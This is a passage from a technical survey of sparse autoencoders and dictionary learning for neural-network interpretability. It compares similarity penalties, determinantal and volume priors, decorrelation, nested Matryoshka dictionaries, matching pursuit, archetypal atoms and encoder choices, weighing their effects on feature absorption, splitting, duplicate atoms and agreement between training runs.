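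The duplicate count is an average over four cosine thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, so it includes atoms for features that are merely related. Even so, a penalty only on atoms that fire together removed essentially all of them. The lack of an encoder helps explain this. FISTA starts every coefficient at zero and updates it using only the atom's inner product with the remaining error, so two exact copies always get the same coefficient. In an ordinary SAE, copies can have different encoder vectors and fire on different inputs, in which case a penalty on joint firing would not affect them.

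The penalty didn't prevent splitting. Between 45% and 55% of the reproducible atoms in small ConSDL dictionaries had at least two counterparts in dictionaries four times as large, compared with 12–37% for ReLU SAEs. On CLIP, an image model, one atom for golden retrievers corresponds to six atoms, including ones for fur, tails and puppies. Each of the six has a cosine of 0.65–0.75 with the original and about 0.5 with the others. Choi and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of finer concepts. The splitting calculation also predicts this pattern, since its atoms $(p+c_i)/\sqrt2$ have cosine 0.71 with the parent $p$ and 0.5 with each other.

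### Which faults each penalty can reach

| Method | Pairs that enter the penalty | Weight of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| OrtSAE | Each atom and its nearest neighbour | The same for all latents |
| C²R | Each atom and its nearest neighbour | Grows with both latents' activity over a batch |
| iSAE | All pairs among the $2k$ highest-scoring latents on an input | Grows with how often both are in that set |
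| ConSDL | Each active atom and the most similar atom active with it | Zero below the margin, very high for near-copies |

The ConSDL penalty is zero for both the absorbed dictionary, with atoms $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, and the true one, so it can't favour either. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent latent fires on $p$ and the child latent on $p+c$, and no input makes both fire. The true atoms do fire together, but they are perpendicular. Partial absorption does increase the penalty. In the earlier calculation with a tilted child atom, both latents fire until the tilt reaches 45°, so the pair adds to the penalty once its cosine exceeds the margin and stops adding to it when absorption is complete. In an SAE whose loss rewards absorption, a penalty of this kind would discourage partial absorption but not complete absorption.

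ConSDL itself may be less prone to absorption than this suggests. Its dictionary update has no sparsity term, and both dictionaries reconstruct the two inputs exactly after refitting, so the update would leave either one unchanged. Choi and colleagues did not generate hierarchical data or measure absorption, so it is unknown which dictionary training reaches on such data.

The iSAE penalty misses the pair for a different reason, which is that the training code scores latents on one input at a time. The theorem's sets would include the pair, because one of two independent inputs can contain the parent alone and the other the child. With the encoder vectors $p-c$ and $\sqrt2\,c$ from the earlier example, on each input, the latent that doesn't fire scores exactly zero, and hundreds of unrelated latents with small nonzero scores rank above it.

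C²R does penalize the pair, with a weight of $0.71^2 = 0.5$ times the latents' activity. Of the three methods, it is best suited to absorption and to composites that share an ingredient, provided the atoms are similar enough. For "short" and "starts with S", whose decoder vectors had a cosine of about 0.07, the weight would be 0.005. ConSDL is better suited to duplicates. iSAE suits a dictionary that is reasonably stable but allows several codes for the same input. On Pythia-160M, however, it improved agreement between runs only for the codes of a separate solver, not for those of the SAE's own encoder. None of the penalties can undo a collapse, because the dictionary lacks the atom that should be compared with the merged one.

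Because of its wider reach, C²R may also push apart latents that should be left alone. Like an absorbed parent and its child, the latent for "they" and the latent for "he" and "she" have similar atoms (cosine 0.76) and fire on different tokens. C²R pushes the two latents in each pair apart, while ConSDL leaves both pairs alone. If the model has separate but similar features for the two kinds of pronoun, the pronoun latents should be left alone and the absorbed pair should be pushed apart. Neither the angle between the atoms nor the absence of joint firing distinguishes the two cases.

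## Diversity priors: determinants, volume and decorrelation

The penalties described so far compare atoms in pairs, but a determinant measures a whole set of atoms. It can therefore serve as a prior, a probability distribution that favours some dictionaries or supports before any data are observed. Training with a prior means adding its negative logarithm to the loss.

### The determinant as a squared volume

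A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over sets. Batmanghelich, Quon and colleagues (2014), in *Diversifying Sparsity Using Variational Determinantal Point Processes*, define it through a matrix of similarities. If the similarities are inner products between atoms, the probability of a set $S$ is

$$P(S) \propto \det G_S,$$

where $G_S$ is the Gram matrix of the atoms in $S$. This determinant is the squared volume of the box that has the atoms as its edges. It is 1 for perpendicular atoms of length one, and close to zero if some atom is nearly a combination of the others.

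For two atoms with cosine $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$, so the prior adds $-\log(1-c^2) = c^2 + \tfrac12c^4 + \dots$ to the loss. This penalty is close to $c^2$ when $c$ is small, but it grows without bound as $|c|$ approaches 1. *Entropy of Overcomplete Kernel Dictionaries* (Honeine, 2014) derives $1-c^2$ as the squared error left after approximating one atom by the best multiple of the other.

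| Cosine | Squared-cosine penalty | Determinant penalty | How many times harder the determinant pushes the atoms apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.288 | 1.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.903 | 2.328 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | no limit |

ConSDL's logarithmic penalty is essentially this same function when its margin is zero.

For larger sets, write $G_S = I + H$, so that $H$ contains only the cosines between different atoms. *D5P4* (2026), which uses a DPP to make texts generated in parallel differ from one another, gives an expansion that here becomes

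$$-\log\det G_S = \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H^2) - \tfrac13\operatorname{tr}(H^3) + \dots$$

The first term is the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs of atoms, so when the atoms are nearly perpendicular, a determinant prior is the same as iSAE's penalty up to a constant factor.

The determinant penalty and the sum of squared cosines differ when several atoms overlap. The atoms for "red", "square" and "red square" have squared cosines that add up to 1, but their determinant is zero because the third is a combination of the other two. If 20 punctuation atoms share a component along one direction, so that every pair has cosine 0.5, their squared cosines add up to 47.5, but the determinant penalty is only 10.8 because each atom also has a component the others lack. The determinant therefore penalizes a composite that appears alongside its components more than the sum of squared cosines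 does, and penalizes a family of related features less. Both differences seem desirable, since the related features may be accurate.

The penalty is infinite for exact copies, but enough data can outweigh it for near-copies. Moving two atoms from 1° to 10° apart multiplies the determinant by about 99 regardless of the number of inputs, while the evidence in the data grows with every input. *Priors for Diversity in Generative Latent Variable Models* (Zou and Adams, 2012) therefore raises the determinant to a power $\lambda$, which turns the penalty into $-\lambda\log\det G$. When $\lambda$ is a whole number, this has the same effect as having already observed the same set in $\lambda$ draws from the DPP.

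### More atoms than dimensions

The determinant of an SAE's whole dictionary is always zero, because any $n+1$ vectors in $n$ dimensions are linearly dependent. The prior would give every such dictionary the same infinite penalty, so it couldn't be used to rank them.

Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, called a ridge, makes the determinant positive. But a standard identity shows what remains:

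$$\det(D^\top D + \varepsilon I_m) = \varepsilon^{m-n}\,\det(DD^\top + \varepsilon I_n).$$

The first factor is the same for every dictionary of that size. The second is largest when the atoms cover all dimensions equally, so this determinant has the same flaw as the classical Gram penalty. It equals $\varepsilon^2(2+\varepsilon)^2$ both for four evenly spaced atoms in a plane and for two orthogonal atoms that each appear twice.

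The other option is to apply the determinant to small sets, such as the atoms active on one input. For 80 atoms, this takes about 170,000 multiplications, roughly 0.1% of what the encoder of an SAE with 65,536 latents needs for an activation with 2,304 entries. But like ConSDL's penalty, a determinant over active atoms misses duplicates that activate on different inputs and a fully absorbed parent and child.

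### Priors on the support and priors on the dictionary

A prior on the support changes which of the given atoms explain an input, while a prior on the dictionary changes the atoms themselves. *Diversified Hidden Markov Models for Sequential Labeling* (2019) lists models of both kinds, which place DPPs over the topics of a text collection, selected variables or active neurons.

Batmanghelich and colleagues put the DPP on the support. They study sparse regression, in which a few known variables out of many predict an outcome, and look for the probability of each possible selection given the data (the posterior). There are too many selections to check them all, so they approximate the posterior by

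$$q(S) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i\Big)\det G_S.$$

Training learns a relevance $\theta_i$ for each variable, while the determinant makes similar variables unlikely to appear together. The paper compares this approach with a determinantal point process (DPP) prior, whose posterior it approximates by choosing each variable independently. It warns that a diverse prior doesn't guarantee a diverse posterior.

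In the first test, the method selected genes that distinguish stage I from stage II breast tumours in 668 patients. It measured similarity by the genes' positions in a network of protein interactions. Its selections were significantly more diverse than those of all the other methods, including the DPP prior, and predicted about equally well. The second test chose grid points for predicting July temperatures at 476 sensors across the United States, and measured similarity by inner products. Using the DPP in the approximate posterior performed about the same as using it as the prior. A standard sparse method without a diversity term predicted temperatures more accurately, using grid points that lay closer together. Putting the DPP into the approximate posterior also favours diverse selections, so a diverse selection isn't evidence that the true support is diverse.

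Zou and Adams put the DPP on a model's components, which play the role of the dictionary. One of their models describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Trained on unfiltered newsgroup posts, the ordinary version fills many topics with words such as "the" and "to". With the DPP prior, a few topics collect these common words, leaving the others for subjects such as space travel or Christianity. An SAE would do something similar if it moved a shared punctuation direction out of the atoms for commas and periods into an atom of its own.

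Zou and Adams display clean topics learned with a prior of $\lambda = 10{,}000$, but for classifying documents, $\lambda = 1$ consistently improved the results and large values made them worse. In a second experiment, they used a DPP to spread out the cluster centres that serve as features for image classification. Accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points with 500 training images and by 0.3 with 10,000, with no consistent gain for the full 50,000. As with the speech dictionaries of Sigg and colleagues, the prior helps mainly when data are scarce, and SAEs rarely lack data.

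Other priors directly favor large angles between components instead of using a determinant. *Diversity-Promoting Bayesian Learning of Latent Variable Models* (2017) extends one of these to models with an unlimited number of components.

### Volume with the opposite sign

Volume also appears in proofs of identifiability, but there the best dictionary has the *smallest* volume. In *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, Hu and Huang (2023) assume that $X = DC$ exactly, with as many atoms as dimensions. Each row of $C$ holds one latent's activations on all inputs. Their method minimises $|\det D|$ while requiring the absolute values in each row of $C$ to sum to at most 1. The atoms may have any length.

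The proof compares the volume of the true dictionary $D$ with that of every other exact solution. Any such solution has the form $D' = DW^{-1}$ and $C' = WC$, so its volume is $|\det D|/|\det W|$. The determinant of $W$ is, in absolute value, at most the product of the lengths of its rows. Hu and Huang assume that the true codes are "sufficiently scattered", which implies that every permitted row has length at most 1, and exactly 1 only if it picks out a single latent. Therefore $|\det W| \le 1$, so no other solution has a smaller volume than $D$, and the only solutions with the same volume are reorderings and sign changes of the true one.

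The theorem does not require incoherence, because the angles between the true atoms affect only the factor $|\det D|$, which is the same for every rival. If the data are exact, two true atoms 1° apart are as identifiable as two perpendicular ones.

Rescaling the atoms to length one shows how this criterion relates to a DPP. If $\hat D$ is the rescaled dictionary and $\hat c_j$ is the corresponding row of activations for latent $j$, the quantity to minimise is

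$$\log|\det \hat D| + \sum_j \log\|\hat c_j\|_1.$$

The second term favours sparse activations. The first favours *similar* atoms, and a DPP prior with $\lambda = \tfrac12$ would cancel it exactly.

Checking the scattering condition for a given set of codes is computationally intractable in general. Hu and Huang prove that it holds with high probability if each coefficient is independently either zero or Gaussian and there are at least on the order of $m\log m$ inputs. Hierarchies violate this independence. Suppose a parent feature $p$ occurs alone on a fraction $r$ of inputs and together with its child $c$ on a fraction $q$, always at strength 1. In units of the number of inputs, the true dictionary has volume $(r+q)q$ and the absorbed one has volume $rq$. If half of the parent's occurrences include the child, absorption halves the volume, so this criterion favours it too.

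Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, extend the result to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. They minimise $\tfrac12\log\det DD^\top$, which remains finite for such dictionaries, plus a weighted sum of the latents' total activations. They require a stronger scattering condition, and their probabilistic version assumes that every support of a given size is equally likely. They summarise the required number of inputs as proportional to $(m^2/n)\log(m^2/n)$, or about 27 million for $m = 65{,}536$ atoms in $n = 2{,}304$ dimensions. That summary treats the share of active atoms, $k/m$, as a constant. Their full bound has an extra factor of $\tfrac12(m/k)^2$, which raises the requirement to about $4\times10^{13}$ inputs for $k = 40$ active atoms.

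The experiments use small dictionaries. Hu and Huang's algorithm reached the optimum in all 100 runs with 20 atoms. Hu and Huang also tested up to 50 synthetic atoms, and 64 atoms for image patches. Sun and Huang recovered a dictionary of 20 atoms in 10 dimensions almost exactly.

### Decorrelated activations

A determinant can also measure the diversity of the latents' activations instead of their atoms. The determinant of their covariance matrix splits into two parts:

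$$\log\det\operatorname{Cov}(f) = \sum_j\log\operatorname{Var}(f_j) + \log\det\operatorname{Corr}(f).$$

The first part tends to minus infinity if any latent becomes constant, as dead latents are, and the second part does the same if any two latents become perfectly correlated.

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, uses both ideas in a network that has an encoder but no decoder. Each unit outputs a distance $d_j$ from the input to a learned prototype, and the loss is

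$$-\log\sum_j e^{-d_j} \;-\; \lambda_1\sum_j\log\operatorname{Var}(d_j) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|\operatorname{Corr}(d)-I\|_F^2.$$

The first term is low when at least one prototype is close to the input, but it doesn't stop all the distances from becoming zero. The variance term prevents that, and the last term penalises correlated units. Oursland trained versions with 64 units on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Redundancy in the table is the sum of squared correlations over all ordered pairs of different units, which can't exceed 4,032.

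| Terms in the loss | Dead units | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 64 of 64 | – |
| Distance and variance | 0 | 1,875 |
| Distance, variance and decorrelation | 0 | 29 |
| Variance and decorrelation | 0 | 28 |

The variance term prevented dead units and the decorrelation term prevented redundancy, even without the distance term, as the last row shows. Oursland describes the units in the second row as nearly identical, but a total of 1,875 corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.68.

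A classifier trained on the network's outputs recognised 93.4% of digits, compared with 90.3% for a basic SAE and about 92% for the raw pixels. Only 27% of the outputs were nonzero, which Oursland counts as sparsity. But in this network zero means a close match, so a typical input matches most of the prototypes. The network also has far fewer units than input dimensions, so the test doesn't involve superposition.

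Decorrelating activations and keeping atoms dissimilar are different goals, and they conflict when features form a hierarchy. Suppose a parent feature is present on 10% of inputs and its child on half of those, both at constant strength. Latents that correctly track the two features have a correlation of 0.69, because the child never occurs without the parent. After complete absorption, the latents never fire together and their correlation is $-0.05$. The decorrelation penalty on the pair falls by more than 99%, so in an SAE it would encourage absorption. The correlation is zero when the parent latent keeps 5% of its strength on the child's inputs.

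Decorrelating the latents moves their correlation into the atoms. For an exact code, $\operatorname{Cov}(x) = D\operatorname{Cov}(f)D^\top$, and the data determine the left side. If the features are correlated and their directions are perpendicular, making the latents uncorrelated forces the atoms to overlap. With as many atoms as dimensions, requiring both uncorrelated latents and perpendicular atoms leaves only the principal components of the data, which in this example are mixtures of parent and child. Decorrelation is better suited to duplicates that fire together. It barely affects duplicates that fire on different inputs, because their correlation is already slightly negative.

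### What has reached language models

No published SAE for a language model appears to use a determinant over more than two atoms, a volume term or a decorrelation penalty, and Oursland lists language-model activations as untested. The similarity penalties tried on language models are mostly squared cosines, as in OrtSAE, iSAE and the work of Miller and colleagues. ConSDL's penalty on pairs of active atoms comes closest to a determinant prior. A simple next experiment would replace iSAE's sum of squared cosines with the log-determinant of the same 80 atoms. The two penalties would differ most for near-copies and for composites that appear alongside their components.

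## Training experiments that change the structure or the encoder instead

The penalties and priors described so far all act on the similarity between atoms or between their activations. If that similarity is mostly a symptom, removing its cause should reduce the faults without a penalty or prior of this kind. Researchers have tried nesting dictionaries inside one another, choosing atoms one at a time, building atoms out of data points, and replacing the single-pass encoder.

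### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which consists of the first latents of the next larger one. Bussmann and colleagues trained one on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. At each training step, the algorithm:

1. computes a single sparse code with BatchTopK, as in an ordinary SAE;
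2. reconstructs the activation five times, first from the first 2,048 latents alone, then from the first 6,144, and so on;
3. adds up the five squared errors.

With $M$ as the set of dictionary sizes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m'\in M}\Big\|x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i\le m'} f_i\,d_i\Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}(x).$$

The loss has no term for the angles between atoms. It discourages absorption because each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the input without the latents that only the larger ones contain. Take the perpendicular parent $p$ and child $c$ from the absorption example, and suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for the parent but none for the child. On the input $p+c$, that dictionary's squared error is 1 if the parent latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. A gap in the parent latent therefore adds 1 to the error at every level that lacks the child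 latent. Absorption reduces an L1 penalty on the full code by only $0.59\lambda$, so even with one such level it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1.7. A penalty that strong would shrink a feature of strength 1 to 0.15.

This protection doesn't cover a parent and child that enter the dictionary at the same level, because every reconstruction then includes both latents or neither. The last level alone adds 34,816 latents. Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption with five levels than with three, and slightly less again with ten, as expected if more levels separate more parents from their children.

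They compared the five-level Matryoshka SAE with a BatchTopK SAE at layer 12, training both on the same 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance of the activations, 70% against 72%, but at higher L0 the language model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstructions. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAE's results stayed steady or improved on almost all measures, while those of other designs often got worse.

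The atoms of Matryoshka SAEs also became less similar, although no term in the loss directly encouraged this. In a comparison of SAEs with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka decoder vectors, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. This fits the view that much of the similarity in ordinary SAEs comes from absorption and composition. In the direct comparisons with OrtSAEs, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption even though their atoms were more similar.

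The absorption rate of 0.49 for BatchTopK is about twice the rate in the experiments on OrtSAE and C²R, which used a higher L0 and different training text. Absorption rates are therefore comparable only within a study.

#### The cost of the narrow levels

The smallest dictionary is a very narrow SAE, so it mixes correlated features, which is the hedging seen on synthetic data. Suppose that the parent occurs alone on a fraction $r$ of inputs and with its child on a fraction $q$. Let the parent latent fire at strength 1 in both cases, with the atom $p+\varepsilon c$. The inner dictionary's average error is $q(1-\varepsilon)^2 + r\varepsilon^2$. In the full dictionary, the child latent can supply whatever part of $c$ is missing, but an error of $r\varepsilon^2$ remains on inputs without the child. If the two levels have equal weight, the total is lowest at

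$$\varepsilon = \frac{q}{q+2r}.$$

If half of the parent's occurrences include the child, the parent's atom contains a third of a unit of $c$. Giving the inner levels less weight reduces this mixing but also weakens the protection against absorption. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each level by the number of latents it adds, the language model's loss fell to about the BatchTopK level, but absorption rose.

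Training with five levels took about 50% longer, a larger increase than in the OrtSAE experiments. The benefit may also depend on the task. On models trained only on chess or Othello, where the board supplies known features, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs at an L0 of up to 150 and somewhat worse above that.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that nesting doesn't make training runs agree either. To address this, the paper trains repeatedly, each time keeping the encoder vectors of the latents that matter most to the language model's predictions and starting the rest from scratch. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been chosen in both of the last two selections. These latents are repeatedly useful, but their repeated selection isn't evidence that independent runs would find them, because each round copies and freezes their encoder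 vectors.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* builds the hierarchy more directly into the SAE's structure. Each latent in a small top-level SAE has its own dictionary of child latents, which can fire only when that parent fires. A different parent, or one of its children, could still fire in place of this parent on some inputs.

### Choosing atoms one at a time

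Matching pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs) keep a single dictionary but encode each activation in steps. In the version from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), each step picks the atom that best matches the remainder, the part of the activation not yet explained, and subtracts that atom's contribution. Orthogonal matching pursuit does the same but also refits the atoms already chosen. The atoms also serve as encoder vectors, so the weights are tied. Each step leaves the remainder perpendicular to the atom just chosen. The inner product of the remainder with a near-copy 10° from that atom is then at most about 17% of the remainder's length, so the encoder is unlikely to choose the near-copy next.

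An MP-SAE can therefore have many similar atoms without using them together. Costa and colleagues tested one on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 atoms and ten steps. Its dictionary had a higher cumulative coherence than those of four ordinary SAEs, but the atoms chosen for any one image were less coherent. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), by the same researchers, reports the same pattern for larger image models. Training can thus produce dissimilar atoms on each input without forcing all atoms apart. However, the synthetic tests of ConSDL showed that MP-SAEs do not remove duplicates.

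*From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that this encoder suits hierarchies in which parent and child directions are perpendicular but siblings may be similar, because subtracting the parent leaves the part specific to the child. The researchers tested this on a tree of 20 features with 11 parents, three of which have three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. Matryoshka SAEs avoided absorption in some runs, but gave siblings negative cosines that the true directions didn't have. When features on the same level had a cosine of 0 or 0.3, the MP-SAE recovered both the atoms and the codes exactly. At 0.6 it recovered them only partially, and at 0.9 it kept parents and children apart but no longer reproduced the similarity between siblings.

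The varying strengths of the features help explain this success. Let an activation be $ap+bc$, with $a$ somewhat larger than $b$, and suppose the dictionary contains $p$ and the absorbed atom $(p+c)/\sqrt2$. Matching pursuit first selects the absorbed atom at strength $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, which leaves a residual of $\tfrac{a-b}{2}(p-c)$. It can then add the missing part of $p$ but cannot remove the surplus of $c$. An ordinary encoder can produce the exact absorbed code in one pass, with strengths $a-b$ for $p$ and $\sqrt2\,b$ for the absorbed atom. Reconstruction error therefore penalizes the absorbed dictionary in an MP-SAE but not in an ordinary SAE.

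However, the experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism, because tied weights alone had prevented absorption in the four-feature experiment. The MP-SAE also kept adding atoms until the remainder was shorter than 0.05, so its training didn't reward using fewer atoms, whereas the other SAEs had to meet a target of 1.36 active latents. With a fixed number of steps, the incentive to absorb returns, because one step reconstructs $p+c$ exactly with the composite but not with either true atom. This may partly explain why matching pursuit SAEs recovered features poorly in *SynthSAEBench* despite having the best reconstruction.

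On four image models, MP-SAEs explained more variance than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents. Running extra steps after training never increases their error, whereas changing $k$ can make a TopK SAE worse. Their main drawback is that they need more computation, because every step compares the remainder with the whole dictionary. Encoding with an L0 of 40 takes about 40 times as much computation as a single-pass encoder.

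### Atoms built from data points

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) is aimed at the disagreement between training runs. It requires every atom to be a weighted average of activations from the data,

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad w_{ij}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1,$$

and can use any of the usual encoders and sparsifiers. The decoder of an ordinary SAE has no such restriction, and the paper found that small changes to the training data could change the learned dictionary considerably. Archetypal atoms must stay inside the convex hull of the data, which is the same for every run on the same data. The experiments covered five dictionary learning methods on four image models at five levels of sparsity. Traditional methods were more stable than SAEs but reconstructed the activations less well, and the archetypal restriction made SAEs more stable.

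The restriction can exclude the true dictionary, though. If every activation is either $p$ or $p+c$, any weighted average contains at least as much of $p$ as of $c$. No permitted atom has a cosine above 0.71 with the true child direction $c$, and the one that reaches 0.71 is the absorbed composite $p+c$. If a child feature never occurs alone, archetypal SAEs could agree across runs because they must all learn a contaminated atom. The paper's results concern stability, so they don't show how often this happens.

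### The encoder as a cause

An ordinary encoder can be seen as an iterative solver that stops after one step, as Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show. Leaving out the biases, the solver repeats

$$f \leftarrow \sigma\big(f + D^\top(x - Df)\big).$$

The first step from $f=0$ gives $\sigma(D^\top x)$, the output of a tied encoder. Later steps correct for overlap between atoms. In the earlier example of three atoms at 120°, the first three steps for an activation whose exact code is $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ give $(0.3, 0, 0)$, $(0.3, 0.15, 0)$ and $(0.375, 0.15, 0)$. Further steps converge to the exact code.

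Training the encoder's weights separately can't always make up for the missing steps. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE encoder can fail to find the right code even when a solver would succeed. To see why, suppose that any two of $m$ features can occur together, at varying strengths. For latent $i$ to output its feature's exact strength, its encoder row must have inner product 1 with $d_i$ and 0 with every other atom. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}D$ would then be the $m\times m$ identity, which has rank $m$, but its rank can't exceed the number of dimensions $n$, which is smaller than $m$. The encoder may still pick the right latents and get only their strengths wrong. O'Neill and colleagues also found that stronger encoders produced much better codes for little extra computation.

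*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes the problem to the dictionary instead. It compared SAEs with solvers on synthetic data, using the average correlation between estimated and true feature strengths. The correlation came close to 1 for solvers once there were enough dimensions, but levelled off at 0.2–0.5 for SAEs. Replacing a trained SAE's encoder with FISTA, the solver that ConSDL uses, didn't close the gap, because many learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. With a good dictionary, the solver succeeded at every scale tested.

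The encoder may still be partly responsible, since the decoder learns from the codes that the encoder produces. Methods that use a solver throughout training give this explanation some support. ConSDL recovered synthetic dictionaries that SAEs failed to recover. BeFOND, an encoder-free method from *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), also recovered synthetic dictionaries better than SAEs, and its advantage grew with the amount of superposition. On language models, its individual latents detected concepts better than those of public SAEs trained on much more data. But BeFOND also speeds up the learning of rare features, so its results can't be attributed to better encoding alone. A stronger encoder also doesn't always help, since the five-step version of iSAE reduced agreement between runs on Pythia-160M.

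#### Absorption with and without a shared encoder

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute several faults to the encoder: absorption, splitting, dead latents and latents that fire too often. Amortised inference means using one shared encoder for all inputs instead of solving for each code separately. During training, greater sparsity typically worsened several of these faults. Reducing or removing the reliance on the shared encoder significantly improved various measures of them. The paper also proposes LocA-SAE, a compromise that needs less compute and shares encoding only within groups of similar latents.

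These results seem to conflict with the proofs that sparsity itself favours absorption. Shi and colleagues caution that the original argument by Chanin and colleagues compares only one family of dictionaries with fixed feature strengths, so it doesn't prove that the best dictionary absorbs. Dorrell's condition does not have this limitation, and it rules out separate atoms for a strict hierarchy under an L1 penalty even with an exact solver. A better solver also can't repair an absorbed dictionary after training. If the only relevant atoms are $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, the parent latent is inactive in the only exact code for the input $p+c$.

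Measured absorption could still fall when absorption is partial, because a solver would make the parent latent fire weakly where a crude encoder might leave it silent. The original absorption rate would then improve even though the child's atom stayed contaminated. Training with a solver might also fail to reach the absorbed optimum. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that a code closer to the solver's does not necessarily represent the intended features.

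A better encoder can therefore correct feature strengths and remove false firings caused by overlap. It can also revive a latent whose atom would be useful but whose encoder score never reaches the threshold. It doesn't prevent all dead latents, because an atom that the solver never selects receives no updates, as happened to most of ConSDL's atoms without the refitting step. Splitting, absorption and composition can remain even when the codes are perfect, because they can improve a sparse objective.

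The table lists only effects measured against ordinary SAEs in the same experiment, and a dash means there is no such comparison. The columns can't be ranked because the Matryoshka figures come from Gemma 2 2B, the MP-SAE result from the synthetic tree, and the archetypal result from image models. The last column summarises the experiments of Sun and colleagues.

| | Matryoshka | MP-SAE | Archetypal | Solving for each code |
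|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption changed | Only the full dictionary must reconstruct | One pass is enough to find the code | Atoms may point anywhere | All inputs can share one encoder |
| Absorption | 0.49 to 0.05 | None at sibling cosines up to 0.3 | – | Reduced |
| Splitting | Three latents per letter to one | – | – | Reduced |
| Composition | Meta-SAE explains 42% instead of 55% | – | – | – |
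| Duplicates | – | – | – | – |
| Collapse | – | – | – | – |
| Dead latents | – | – | – | Reduced |
| Agreement between runs | – | – | Improved | – |
| Main cost | Slightly worse reconstruction, longer training, mixing in narrow levels | One pass over the dictionary per active latent | Can exclude features that never occur alone | Repeated computation for every input |
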